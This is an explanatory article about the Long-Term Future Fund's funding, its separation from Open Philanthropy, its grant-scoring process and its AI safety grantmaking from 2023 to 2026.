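# The Long-Term Future Fund under Caleb Parikh, 2023 to 2026

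## The fund and its position in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants from 2017 to 2026, mostly to people working to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Anyone could donate to it or apply for a grant. A handful of fund managers read the applications and chose which to fund. Nearly all of them worked part-time and had other jobs in the field. Many of the grants paid a single researcher to work on a project for six months or a year. Others helped a new organisation get started or paid for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time.

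The fund came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It took its name and purpose from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to worry about disasters from which civilisation might never recover, such as an engineered pandemic. The LTFF's managers worried most about advanced AI, so most of the fund's money went to AI safety, which is technical and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

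Most of the public record of the fund's thinking is on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Much of it is by Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, and Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a fund manager. They post there as calebp and Linch.

Donors did not have to be longtermists to find the grants worthwhile. When a sceptic of longtermism complained about the fund in the comments on Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), someone replied on the fund's behalf that relatively few grants depended on longtermism, but that many probably depended on there being a real chance of a large AI or biological catastrophe in the next 20 to 100 years.

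Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund had been broadly longtermist but in practice had come to focus mostly on AI. When someone asked him on the forum about other global risks, he replied as calebp, in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, that the fund rarely supported anything outside AI and biosecurity, and that even biosecurity grants had become uncommon. The exceptions were occasional grants for forecasting, for research on humanity's long-run strategy, and for "fieldbuilding", meaning work that brings new people into a field.

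The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report to donors, lists 27 grants and gives a fair idea of the range of work the fund supported. The smallest grant was $2,491 for a paper or blog post applying ideas from cognitive science and evolution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Daniel Filan got $5,280 for technical help with a podcast about AI risk. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, got $35,000 to test a hypothesis about how AI systems form concepts. David Krueger, newly appointed at Cambridge, got up to $200,000 for students and computers at his new AI safety lab. The largest grant, $250,000, paid for a PhD. A few grants had nothing to do with AI, such as $18,000 towards an Oxford doctorate on modelling viral pandemics.

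EA Funds ran the LTFF and three other funds. Two covered animal welfare and global health, and the third, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), paid for projects that served the effective altruism community. EA Funds began in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and became a separate project in 2020, though both remained legally part of the charity Effective Ventures. According to Parikh's update, the four funds together moved more than $35 million in 2022.

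### Growth from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) reports 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Share accepted | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | 16% | about $38,000 |
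| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | 30% | about $34,600 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 paid | $5.4M | 19% | about $38,000 |

The last row comes from *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's report on those eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The average grant hardly changed across the three periods, so the fund grew by making many more grants. Between the first two rows, the number of applications rose about fourfold, and the number of grants rose nearly eightfold because the managers also accepted a larger share of applications.

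Part of the growth came from changes made by Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021. She replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with a form that stayed open all year, which brought in people who could not wait for a deadline and had few other places to apply. She also dropped the rule that every grant had to appear in a public report, so that people who wanted privacy could apply.

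The fund's published figures don't fully agree. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported 327 grants and $12.16 million paid between January 2022 and April 2023, with 37.4% of applications accepted. That acceptance rate is well above the 30% in the table, although the two periods overlap heavily. The fund may have treated undecided applications differently in the two counts. For 2022, its managers reported a total of about $10 million in one post and $12 million in another. On any of these figures, the fund had become several times larger in about two years, with almost no full-time staff.

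### Other funders

Zhang and Parikh believed that the LTFF had made more small grants in the year to March 2023 than any other funder with longtermist or effective altruist motives. They named four other funders in the same area. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was by far the biggest and had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's own money over the years. The others were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two new funders, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, which LTFF manager Oliver Habryka ran.

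In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Zhang's rough guess was that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams made about as many grants as the LTFF, each 10 to 20 times as large. Based on the LTFF's average grant of $34,600, a typical Open Philanthropy grant would be roughly $350,000 to $700,000. This estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best. Zhang used a public database with a reporting lag, and he pointed out that Open Philanthropy sometimes counted as one programme what the LTFF would have counted as several grants.

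One questioner asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the LTFF's best applicants itself. Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety research at the time, and only one person working full-time on grants in that area. She warned against concluding that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. If she was right, a researcher without connections who wanted $40,000 for a technical project in 2023 had few places to apply, and the LTFF was the most obvious one.

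Other charities had also started to rely on the LTFF. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund takes donations to reduce global catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that from 2023 Giving What We Can had relied on just two organisations to allocate this fund, one of which was EA Funds, through the LTFF.

### After the FTX collapse

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund had been another large source of money. It was the longtermist grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it started that year with the aim of giving away a great deal very quickly, partly through individuals it authorised to make grants on its behalf. It shut down when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

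People who had been counting on that money turned to the remaining funders. The LTFF received more applications, and its decisions mattered more because rejected applicants had fewer alternatives. Habryka estimated that the fund's grant volume had grown roughly fivefold over one to two years, and thought the eight months before September 2023 had been especially heavy. The annual totals can't confirm a jump at the time of the collapse, because the year to March 2023 includes months before and after it. They do show that demand stayed high afterwards, at about 75 applications a month from May 2023, compared with 73 a month in the year to March.

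Applications from participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were another cause besides FTX. A questioner in the September session quoted the fund's explanation that many participants were asking for money to continue work they had begun there. The fund considered these applications urgent and better than usual.

Parikh wrote in August 2023 that donations to the LTFF and the EAIF had been falling for a year. He attributed this partly to the poor performance of cryptocurrency and technology shares, in which a number of donors held their wealth. He expected the public to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month if nothing changed, whereas the fund had granted about $760,000 a month in the year to March 2023. At the end of August, Linch and calebp (2023) asked the forum's readers for money in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*.

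Because of the shortage, the fund raised its funding bar (the average score an application needed), and the share of applications it accepted fell to 19% in the eleven months from May 2023.

### Caleb Parikh and the other managers

Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds in the summer of 2023. He also evaluated applications for the LTFF, and most of the grants he handled were for technical AI safety research or fieldbuilding. He had previously been a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, worked on global health policy, and been a contractor for the CEA team that handles complaints and safety problems in the community.

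In August 2023 Parikh, as head of EA Funds, announced the LTFF's separation from Open Philanthropy. He said that the chairs of the LTFF and the EAIF, who both also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down. By early September he was describing himself as interim chair of the EAIF. Bergal still chaired the LTFF, and Habryka understood that she would leave in October.

That month Zhang advertised for a successor in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (2023), offering a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. By June 2024 the fund had stopped considering new applicants, and Zhang and colleagues were calling Parikh the interim LTFF chair. He therefore took over between October 2023 and June 2024, and from then on led both the fund and the organisation that ran it.

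Zhang did much of the writing. He had been a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and by September 2023 he was working close to full-time for the LTFF. The forum lists fifteen posts on EA Funds business under calebp, Parikh's account, between August 2023 and February 2025, including co-authored ones. Ten came from Zhang's account and three from Parikh's. Some were joint work. For the post on marginal grants, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up what they would cost, and Zhang then turned a random selection into fictional examples. In other posts, Zhang sometimes writes in the first person and gives opinions that are clearly his own. Lawyers at Effective Ventures also reviewed the major posts he wrote for EA Funds.

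It matters who said what, partly because the managers disagreed about basic things. In the advertisement, Zhang admitted to "significant strategic confusion" inside the fund. The managers had not settled how far to prioritise AI over other risks such as pandemics, or whether to be more openly hostile to the interests of the big AI companies. They also disagreed about the value of funding independent researchers, a large part of the LTFF's spending, compared with established organisations.

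Some of these arguments took place in public. When a forum user complained in September 2023 about the fund's slow replies to applicants, Zhang called part of the criticism "very fair", and Parikh answered that it was not. Another time, readers of LessWrong, a related discussion site that Habryka runs, asked whether the fund's work might have done more harm than good. Several managers replied but could not strongly assure them that it had not. Zhang later guessed that he and the others who had replied were gloomier than the fund's typical manager. Even in the post announcing the closure, Parikh said he was speaking for himself and that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it.

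### Timeline

- 2 August 2023: Parikh announces that Open Philanthropy will match public donations to the LTFF instead of giving it a fixed grant.
- 21 December 2023: Zhang reports that donors have used up the whole of the LTFF's match.
- June 2024: The fund's report on its grants up to March names Parikh as interim chair.
- 2025: EA Funds agrees to merge with CEA.
- 11 August 2026: Parikh announces that the LTFF is closing, and Lowe Lundin introduces its replacement in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

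## Raising money independently of Open Philanthropy

### Ties before August 2023

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding and 84% of the EAIF's. It also covered all of EA Funds' operating budget, about $700,000 a year. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists a $3.37 million grant for May 2023, part of it for operating costs and the rest for the LTFF and the EAIF to regrant. An earlier Good Ventures grant of $3.15 million included $150,000 for operations.

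The two organisations also shared staff. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of the LTFF. Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, joined in November 2022. Both worked for the funds as volunteers. At Open Philanthropy they reported to Claire Zabel, a senior programme officer who also sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed EA Funds. Zabel met Parikh regularly to hear how EA Funds was doing and to advise him on strategy.

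In his *EA Funds organisational update* of 2 August 2023, Parikh pointed out some limits to Open Philanthropy's influence. Most of the LTFF's money had come from other donors, and Open Philanthropy's grants carried few restrictions. Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did, although Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal.

### Reasons for separating

Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff proposed to Parikh that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy separate. Both sides had become keener on a visibly independent grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund shut down. Parikh hoped that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single funder, and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also pay for work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and each organisation would be less likely to suffer for the other's actions.

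As an example of Open Philanthropy's influence on the funds, he said several conversations had shown him that some fund managers wanted to give its views more weight in grant decisions than he thought necessary. This was also more weight than the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds wanted to give them.

When a forum commenter asked how the separation would bring in more diverse perspectives, Parikh replied that the managers would look for the grants they judged most cost-effective and would not set out to oppose Open Philanthropy's view. He at first added that they had no explicit plan to increase diversity, but withdrew that line after the commenter objected that greater diversity was the first benefit in Parikh's post. In a footnote to their appeal at the end of August, Linch and calebp predicted no substantive shift in worldview, only a somewhat lower chance of repeating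 Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

The changes went beyond the departure of the two chairs. Parikh would give his updates to a board member who did not work for Open Philanthropy. Future fund chairs were unlikely to be Open Philanthropy employees, though ordinary fund managers still could be. A temporary donation match would replace the fixed grant.

Parikh listed three drawbacks. EA Funds would have to spend much more of its time raising money. The two funds would probably run short and have to turn down promising applications, including some that other funders in the field would have considered good enough. He also expected trouble replacing the chairs, because he had already found it hard to hire fund managers. He admitted that he had put little time into looking after donors. According to an estimate in EA Funds' reply to a commenter, its staff spent something like 100 times as long evaluating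 and ranking grants as fundraising.

In her section of the post, Zabel wrote that she wanted the two funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, and to have time to find other supporters while they continued to fund strong applicants. The match would add weight to the judgement of outside donors who had looked at the funds and liked them. She warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement. In Open Philanthropy's experience, the funds had reasonable processes and often supported valuable projects that its own staff had not come across. But she also wanted to save Open Philanthropy's money for the projects it thought best, and she said the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to its other longtermist grantmaking.

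### The match and its arithmetic

For six months from 2 August, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 that the public gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds together, or more than about $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and related causes. Zabel explained that matching such donors could leave the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors. The funds also had to keep operating much as they had before. They could do other things, but Open Philanthropy would not match donations for those, which limited the freedom to experiment that Parikh had hoped for.

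Parikh was confident that the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar. The match would turn the expected $120,000 a month from the public into $360,000, leaving a monthly gap of $640,000. Since the match would also triple any new donations, he calculated that another $213,000 a month, or about $1.27 million over the six months, would close the gap.

That calculation left out the cap. The public would have given about $2 million in all ($720,000 expected plus the extra $1.27 million), and a full match would have cost Open Philanthropy $4 million. But Open Philanthropy would contribute at most $3.5 million in matching funds, a limit reached once the public had given $1.75 million. Each public dollar beyond that added only one dollar to the fund. To spend $6 million, the LTFF therefore needed $2.5 million from the public, about $1.78 million more than Parikh expected.

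| Six months from August 2023 | Public | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected donations only | $0.72M | $1.44M | $2.16M |
| 2 August request, without the cap | $2.0M | $4.0M | $6.0M |
| 2 August request, with the cap | $2.0M | $3.5M | $5.5M |
| Enough for $1M a month | $2.5M | $3.5M | $6.0M |
| 29 August appeal | $2.7M | $3.5M | $6.2M |

The appeal of 29 August corrected this. Linch and calebp raised the target to $6.2 million by adding $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs, and rounded expected donations down to $700,000. With the match, those donations would come to $2.1 million, leaving $4.1 million to raise. The next $1.05 million from the public would attract another $2.1 million and exhaust the match. The last $950,000 or so would have to come from the public alone. Altogether, they asked the public for $2.7 million.

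They also argued that the match increased the effect of public donations. Before the match, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra dollar from the public by cutting its own grant by a dollar and spending the money elsewhere, so the donor might in effect have been funding another Open Philanthropy project. With the match, a dollar from the public increased the amount Open Philanthropy gave the fund.

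By 13 September the LTFF had about $1.1 million in the bank or firmly promised. The match would bring this to $3.3 million, enough for about $550,000 of grants a month. Zhang judged that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more money. On 21 December he reported that the LTFF's match was full. The public had therefore given at least $1.75 million in under five months, while Parikh had expected $720,000 in six. The EAIF had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million in matching funds.

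Good Ventures lists a further $5,026,513 for EA Funds that December, for operating costs and grants through the LTFF and the EAIF. This was probably the matching payment. The $3.5 million for the LTFF and $1.3 million for the EAIF total $4.8 million, which would leave a little over $200,000 for operating costs.

### Arguments over the appeal

The LTFF's managers disagreed about how much money it could use well. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, or about $430,000 before matching, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. But he was unsure about the value of raising more than about $2 million. If that figure included matching, as the $1.3 million did, he was unsure about roughly two thirds of the $6.2 million target. He had reservations about the fund and its future, so he had not been fundraising for it in public. Lawrence Chan, a guest fund manager who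 had just read a batch of AI safety applications, was more enthusiastic. He wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

Readers argued more about the urgency. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Most of the $350 figure comes from the match, which turned $100 into $300. The $140 figure reflects urgency alone, and a forum user called TylerMaule found it implausible. He calculated the rate as 160% a year (nearly 300% with compounding). He argued that if the fund valued early money that highly, regular donors should give earlier or take out loans, and the fund should borrow against the donations it expected in December.

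TylerMaule also suggested a way to manage the shortage. Many of the grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay part of each one immediately and the rest when the large donors arrived. As a donor, he would rather support 14 researchers in instalments than 10 up front. Zhang replied that 12-month grants were already hard on independent researchers, and that with only three months of funding, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies.

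Zhang was not sure that he agreed with Parikh's figure either. He was comparing $100,000 that the fund knew about with $140,000 that a donor was privately thinking of giving later, which the fund could not plan around. TylerMaule accepted the preference for the known $100,000 but pointed out that this was a different question from the one Parikh had answered. Parikh had called his numbers a gut impression, and they were soon out of date, since the worst of the shortage had passed two weeks later.

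Asking the public for money also exposed the fund to doubts about AI safety work. One LessWrong user, sapphire, wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that such work was really helping to advance AI. That would have been more than a tenth of the amount the fund was seeking from the public.

### Was the match an exit grant?

Forum user MichaelStJules asked what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the matching money. Parikh did not have a good sense of this, but he took Open Philanthropy's large past grants and its decision to offer the match as some evidence that it valued donations to the funds more highly than its alternatives.

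MichaelStJules suggested instead that the match might be a final grant, like the large one with which Open Philanthropy had ended its work on criminal justice reform. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants so far that about half of its previous ones would no longer pass, and he thought the LTFF might now fall below it. Even if the LTFF still passed, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and it would have slightly more capacity to do so once Bergal and Daniel stopped working for the funds.

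Parikh's evidence does little to settle this. Open Philanthropy made its earlier grants when its bar was lower, and a funder that was withdrawing might also offer a temporary match. Zabel's statement fits either account. She praised the funds' past work, but she declined to endorse them strongly and wanted to keep money for projects that Open Philanthropy liked better. The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy wanted the LTFF to exist but no longer wanted to be its main institutional backer.

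Zhang pointed out in reply to Parikh that the value of the match to donors depended on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's other grants. The match moves two dollars from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF for each dollar donated. If a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF, a donor's dollar does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) dollars spent by the LTFF. That is 1.2 dollars if *v* is 0.9, and 2.8 if *v* is 0.1. The two-to-one rate therefore overstated the benefit for anyone who thought well of both funders. A donor who thinks the two equally good gains nothing from the match, and for one who prefers Open Philanthropy's grants, the match makes a donation less valuable.

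### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

In the August appeal, Linch and calebp had also planned a separate fund for people who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. One reader, Chris Leong, supported the idea because longtermism had been getting bad press, which might put donors off. Daniel Eth, another guest manager at the LTFF, wanted such a fund because people outside effective altruism were starting to care about AI safety, and some people inside it cared more about AI than about the LTFF's other causes.

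The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, opened in December 2023. It had the same team as the LTFF and no grants of its own yet, so ARM Fund's *Grants* presented AI safety grants that the team had recommended through the LTFF. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its approach to that of a hedge fund or a venture capital firm, which backs many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. The new fund let donors support a narrower purpose than the LTFF's, but the same people would judge applications to both. The ARM Fund outlived the LTFF, and in August 2026 some of the LTFF's managers planned to continue making grants through it part-time.

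### Income from 2024 to 2026

The match got the LTFF through its worst shortage, and by mid-2024 the funding bar had fallen to about its early 2023 level. Even so, the fund had paid out only about $490,000 a month between May 2023 and March 2024, half of what Parikh thought it could spend well. In their report on those months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues expected the bar to vary more than it had before 2023, because the fund now depended more on individual donors. Zhang hoped to find institutions and larger donors to give it a steadier income.

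In December 2024 he made a longer case for the fund on the forum. The LTFF supported early-stage technical AI safety researchers outside the big laboratories and helped people move into the field. It paid for some independent voices when AI companies employed many of the safety researchers, and it could act quickly on new or odd ideas. Other funders did some of this, he wrote, but many had high minimum grants, narrow interests or conflicts of interest. Good Ventures had also recently announced that it was leaving some areas for reasons other than their expected impact, and a well-funded LTFF could take on part of that work. This was probably his best argument for independence, because a fund that relied on Good Ventures' money would have found it harder to support work Good Ventures had left.

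Zhang put the minimum the fund needed at well over $1 million a year. One million dollars would pay for about ten person-years of work at $100,000 each. Split between the two main groups, it would support roughly five to ten people in training and two to five established independent researchers. Zhang was now defending a much smaller sum than the August 2023 target of $1 million a month, though that target was the most the fund could spend well and the new figure was the least that would keep it useful.

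He did not claim that the LTFF had to do this work forever. When he joined in January 2022, there had been serious talk of closing it and handing its functions to another organisation, but most of the proposed replacements had since come to nothing. One reader, who gave to the LTFF by default, wondered whether it should leave most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and focus on what Open Philanthropy would not fund.

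By then, Open Philanthropy was doing more of that work itself. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described support for career changes and research mentorship, and a new open call for projects that would prepare more people to deal with the risks of advanced AI. MichaelStJules had guessed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy might prefer to make its own grants.

Open Philanthropy also continued to pay for EA Funds' administration. In January 2025 it recommended $602,000 for operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics (Open Philanthropy, 2025). This money was not for regranting, so it gave Open Philanthropy no direct part in choosing the LTFF's grants. But a year and a half after the separation began, EA Funds had not found other donors to cover all its running costs.

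The parent charity's accounts make it hard to establish how much the LTFF itself raised in these years. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) combines all four funds and leaves out the charity's American counterpart. In the year to June 2025 the four funds took in £1.67 million through the British charity and spent £2.58 million, so they were drawing on their reserves. The separate account for EA Funds' operations was £141,000 in deficit, which CEA was to cover after the two organisations merged.

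The merger brought the LTFF closer to Open Philanthropy again. Effective Ventures was winding down, and its projects had to find new legal homes. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced that EA Funds and CEA would leave as one organisation under CEA's name, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Open Philanthropy backed CEA, and Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) lists about $3.7 million for CEA in May 2024 alone. The LTFF's managers still chose its grants, but they were again part of an organisation that took large sums from Open Philanthropy, the funder they had tried to move away from.

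Individual donors and outside organisations continued to support the LTFF until the end. Giving What We Can planned to keep sending it a share of the donations its Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when its closure was announced, and Parikh did not give a lack of money as a reason for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Much of the balance was to be distributed through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders choose grants together. Dustin Moskovitz was one of the other funders in its first round.

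## How the fund chose its grants

### Scores and the funding bar

Each application went to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, possible harms and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score was above the funding bar.

According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the funding bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. A hypothetical application that three managers scored at 3.2, 2.6 and 2.4 would average 2.73, so the fund would have funded it in the spring of 2023 and rejected it in August.

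The bar moved this much because the fund spent money more or less as it came in. The managers evened out their spending over a few months but did not usually save from good years for bad ones. They didn't consider themselves experts on when longtermist money was best spent, and a large foundation could invest unspent money more aggressively than they could. Donors had also objected in the past to funds that left money unspent. The drawback was that an applicant's chances depended partly on when they applied. The bar peaked around September 2023 and was probably back to about 2.5 by mid-2024.

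Some decisions went to a vote. Zhang and colleagues describe a vote on a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who examined it closely were not convinced that it met the fund's bar. Habryka supported it because he had heard of many people the group had helped in small ways. The doubters thought the group was taking on too many projects, and worried that newcomers who discovered AI safety through its work might be unimpressed by the field.

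The grant passed. Zhang explained that the fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. He expected a few grants to do most of the good, and thought the fund was more likely to find them by following one person's enthusiasm than everyone's mild approval.

The managers also had a rule against funding anything they expected to do more harm than good, however much money they had. The rule was hard to apply to AI research. The fund gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. Better steering might make AI systems safer, but it might also make them more profitable and speed up their development. Zhang guessed that the fund was right to make the grant, and wrote that he and other managers often found such cases difficult.

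The managers often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report, a reader asked why the managers did not match academic pay instead. Another reader answered that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund could not provide. The managers also fairly regularly offered applicants less than they asked for, to bring a project above the funding bar, though people with well-paid alternatives often found even a 20% cut unattractive.

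### The fictional grants of August 2023

The post on marginal grants was meant to show donors what additional donations would fund. Parikh grouped his ranked list of applications by the budget the fund would need to reach them, and Zhang based the fictional grants on a random selection from each group. With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would pay for everything in the first two groups and about $200,000 worth of the third.

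| Budget for six months | Funding bar | Fictional grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution; $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity team |
| $1M | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety; $120,000 for a year of research on how language models work internally |
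| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations |
| $10M | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important |

The lowest budget, $100,000, was not very realistic. Parikh and Zhang thought that many managers would quit with so little to spend, and that the rest would do more good by referring applicants to other funders. Some managers would also have refused any biosecurity grant at that level. The $7.5 million level was hypothetical too. Before November 2022, when the bar was 2.0, the fund had never received enough good applications to spend that much in six months.

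Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wanted 6 to 12 months of funding for a project that excited their mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant might have joined a reading group on existential risk and have above-average but not exceptional ability. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. A stronger track record would help, and signs of dishonesty or recklessness would count against the applicant.

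The managers admitted several weaknesses in the exercise. They scored each project mainly on how likely it was to deserve funding and did not try to estimate its cost-effectiveness. They also took less care over the exact score when an application was clearly above or below the bar, so the ranking is most reliable around the middle of the table, where the bar had been, and least reliable at the two ends. The descriptions also left out most of what the managers knew about the applicants, whose ability and suitability for the project mattered a great deal. This makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the ranking was sensible.

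### Narrow decisions in 2023 and 2024

By November 2023 the managers had a better idea of their income, and Parikh published ten fictional grants based on applications the fund had narrowly rejected. Each drew on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. They ranged from $7,000 for a paper on how AI models learn social norms to $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research. Nine concerned AI, and the other was a study of how Australia would cope after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

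Three of the ten would have helped someone move into a new job. One was for a software engineer who wanted $50,000 to prepare for a technical role in AI safety. Another applicant needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, to become eligible for US government jobs in AI policy.

A reader worried that the list of rejected projects would discourage good applicants, and suggested adding some grants that had just passed. The reply was that those grants looked much like the rejected projects. When the funding bar fell the following year, Zhang told donors to treat the rejected projects as ones the fund would now narrowly accept.

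In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more borderline cases from the previous six months. Seven were about AI and two about biosecurity, including one for $105,000 to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. None was simply for a career change. Most of the applicants already had publications or the backing of an organisation. The average request was about $63,000, up from $47,000 a year earlier.

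This might mean the fund had become more demanding about experience, but two short lists of fictional grants can't establish that. The lists also aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 list mixed narrow rejections with narrow acceptances. The post did not identify which were which, and one reader complained that this was what they most wanted to know.

### AI safety in practice

The report for May 2023 to March 2024 is a better guide to the fund's priorities. The managers rejected 153 applications without a full evaluation and accepted 159 of the remaining 672, or 23.7%. They recommended $6.29 million in grants, about $0.9 million more than the fund had paid out.

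Zhang and colleagues described 129 of the 141 grants that the fund had paid, worth about $5 million, but did not sort them by subject. The table below groups these grants by their short descriptions, though some could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research and training | 83 | $3.38M |
| AI safety fieldbuilding and outreach | 12 | $0.84M |
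| AI governance and strategy | 10 | $0.18M |
| Biosecurity | 8 | $0.17M |
| Other (rationality groups, forecasting, recovery from disasters) | 10 | $0.35M |
| Unclear | 6 | $0.07M |

About 88% of the money went to AI. One $127,000 grant made up most of the biosecurity total, and several of the others covered only travel to a conference or a short course.

Most of the technical grants were stipends for individuals. At least sixteen supported work connected with MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, and around fifteen were mainly for study or a change of career. More than two dozen involved interpretability, research into what happens inside AI models. By June 2024 the managers had become more selective about grants for "mechanistic" interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, because other funders and employers had become more interested in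 it and the managers wanted to encourage other kinds of research.

A reader of the report asked why there was so little on policy. The fund replied that it received few policy applications, and that newcomers could often get jobs at existing policy organisations instead of seeking money to work alone. Association with effective altruism also made some policy grants awkward to publicise. The public descriptions may therefore understate how much governance work the fund supported, although the managers said they funded less of it than technical work.

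Zhang set out the fund's later priorities in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024). Courses and mentoring programmes now trained many beginners, so the fund was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers. It preferred people who were changing direction mid-career, or who had some training and could already do useful research. More than two thirds of participants in a typical MATS group applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications. Zhang also hoped to seek out projects in information security and in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals.

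The fund also expected to receive some applicants from the EAIF. In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Zhang, Parikh and Barnes (2023) proposed limiting the EAIF to projects that served effective altruism as a whole. Local AI safety groups and introductory AI safety websites would no longer qualify, and the plan directed such projects to the LTFF. A group for professionals in a technology hub could apply to either fund, depending on whether it mostly discussed AI safety or effective altruism. The LTFF already supported this kind of work, so the plan mainly clarified where to apply.

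On 21 April 2025 Parikh, posting as calebp, encouraged people to look beyond charitable projects in a short post called "Consider starting a for-profit company instead". The LTFF could fund companies too, and Parikh later listed grants to for-profits among the unusual grants that had excited him most and had been legally complicated for CEA.

### The video game grant

In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game. The critic argued that donors expected analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities, even when the subject was more speculative.

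Zhang was a fund manager when the LTFF made the grant, but he had not investigated it and did not believe he had voted on it. He apologised if the fund had ever given the impression that it matched GiveWell's standards. He wrote that the average LTFF grant was about $40,000 and the average GiveWell grant was over $5 million, so the LTFF's managers could not examine each grant as thoroughly unless they were more than 100 times as efficient as GiveWell's staff.

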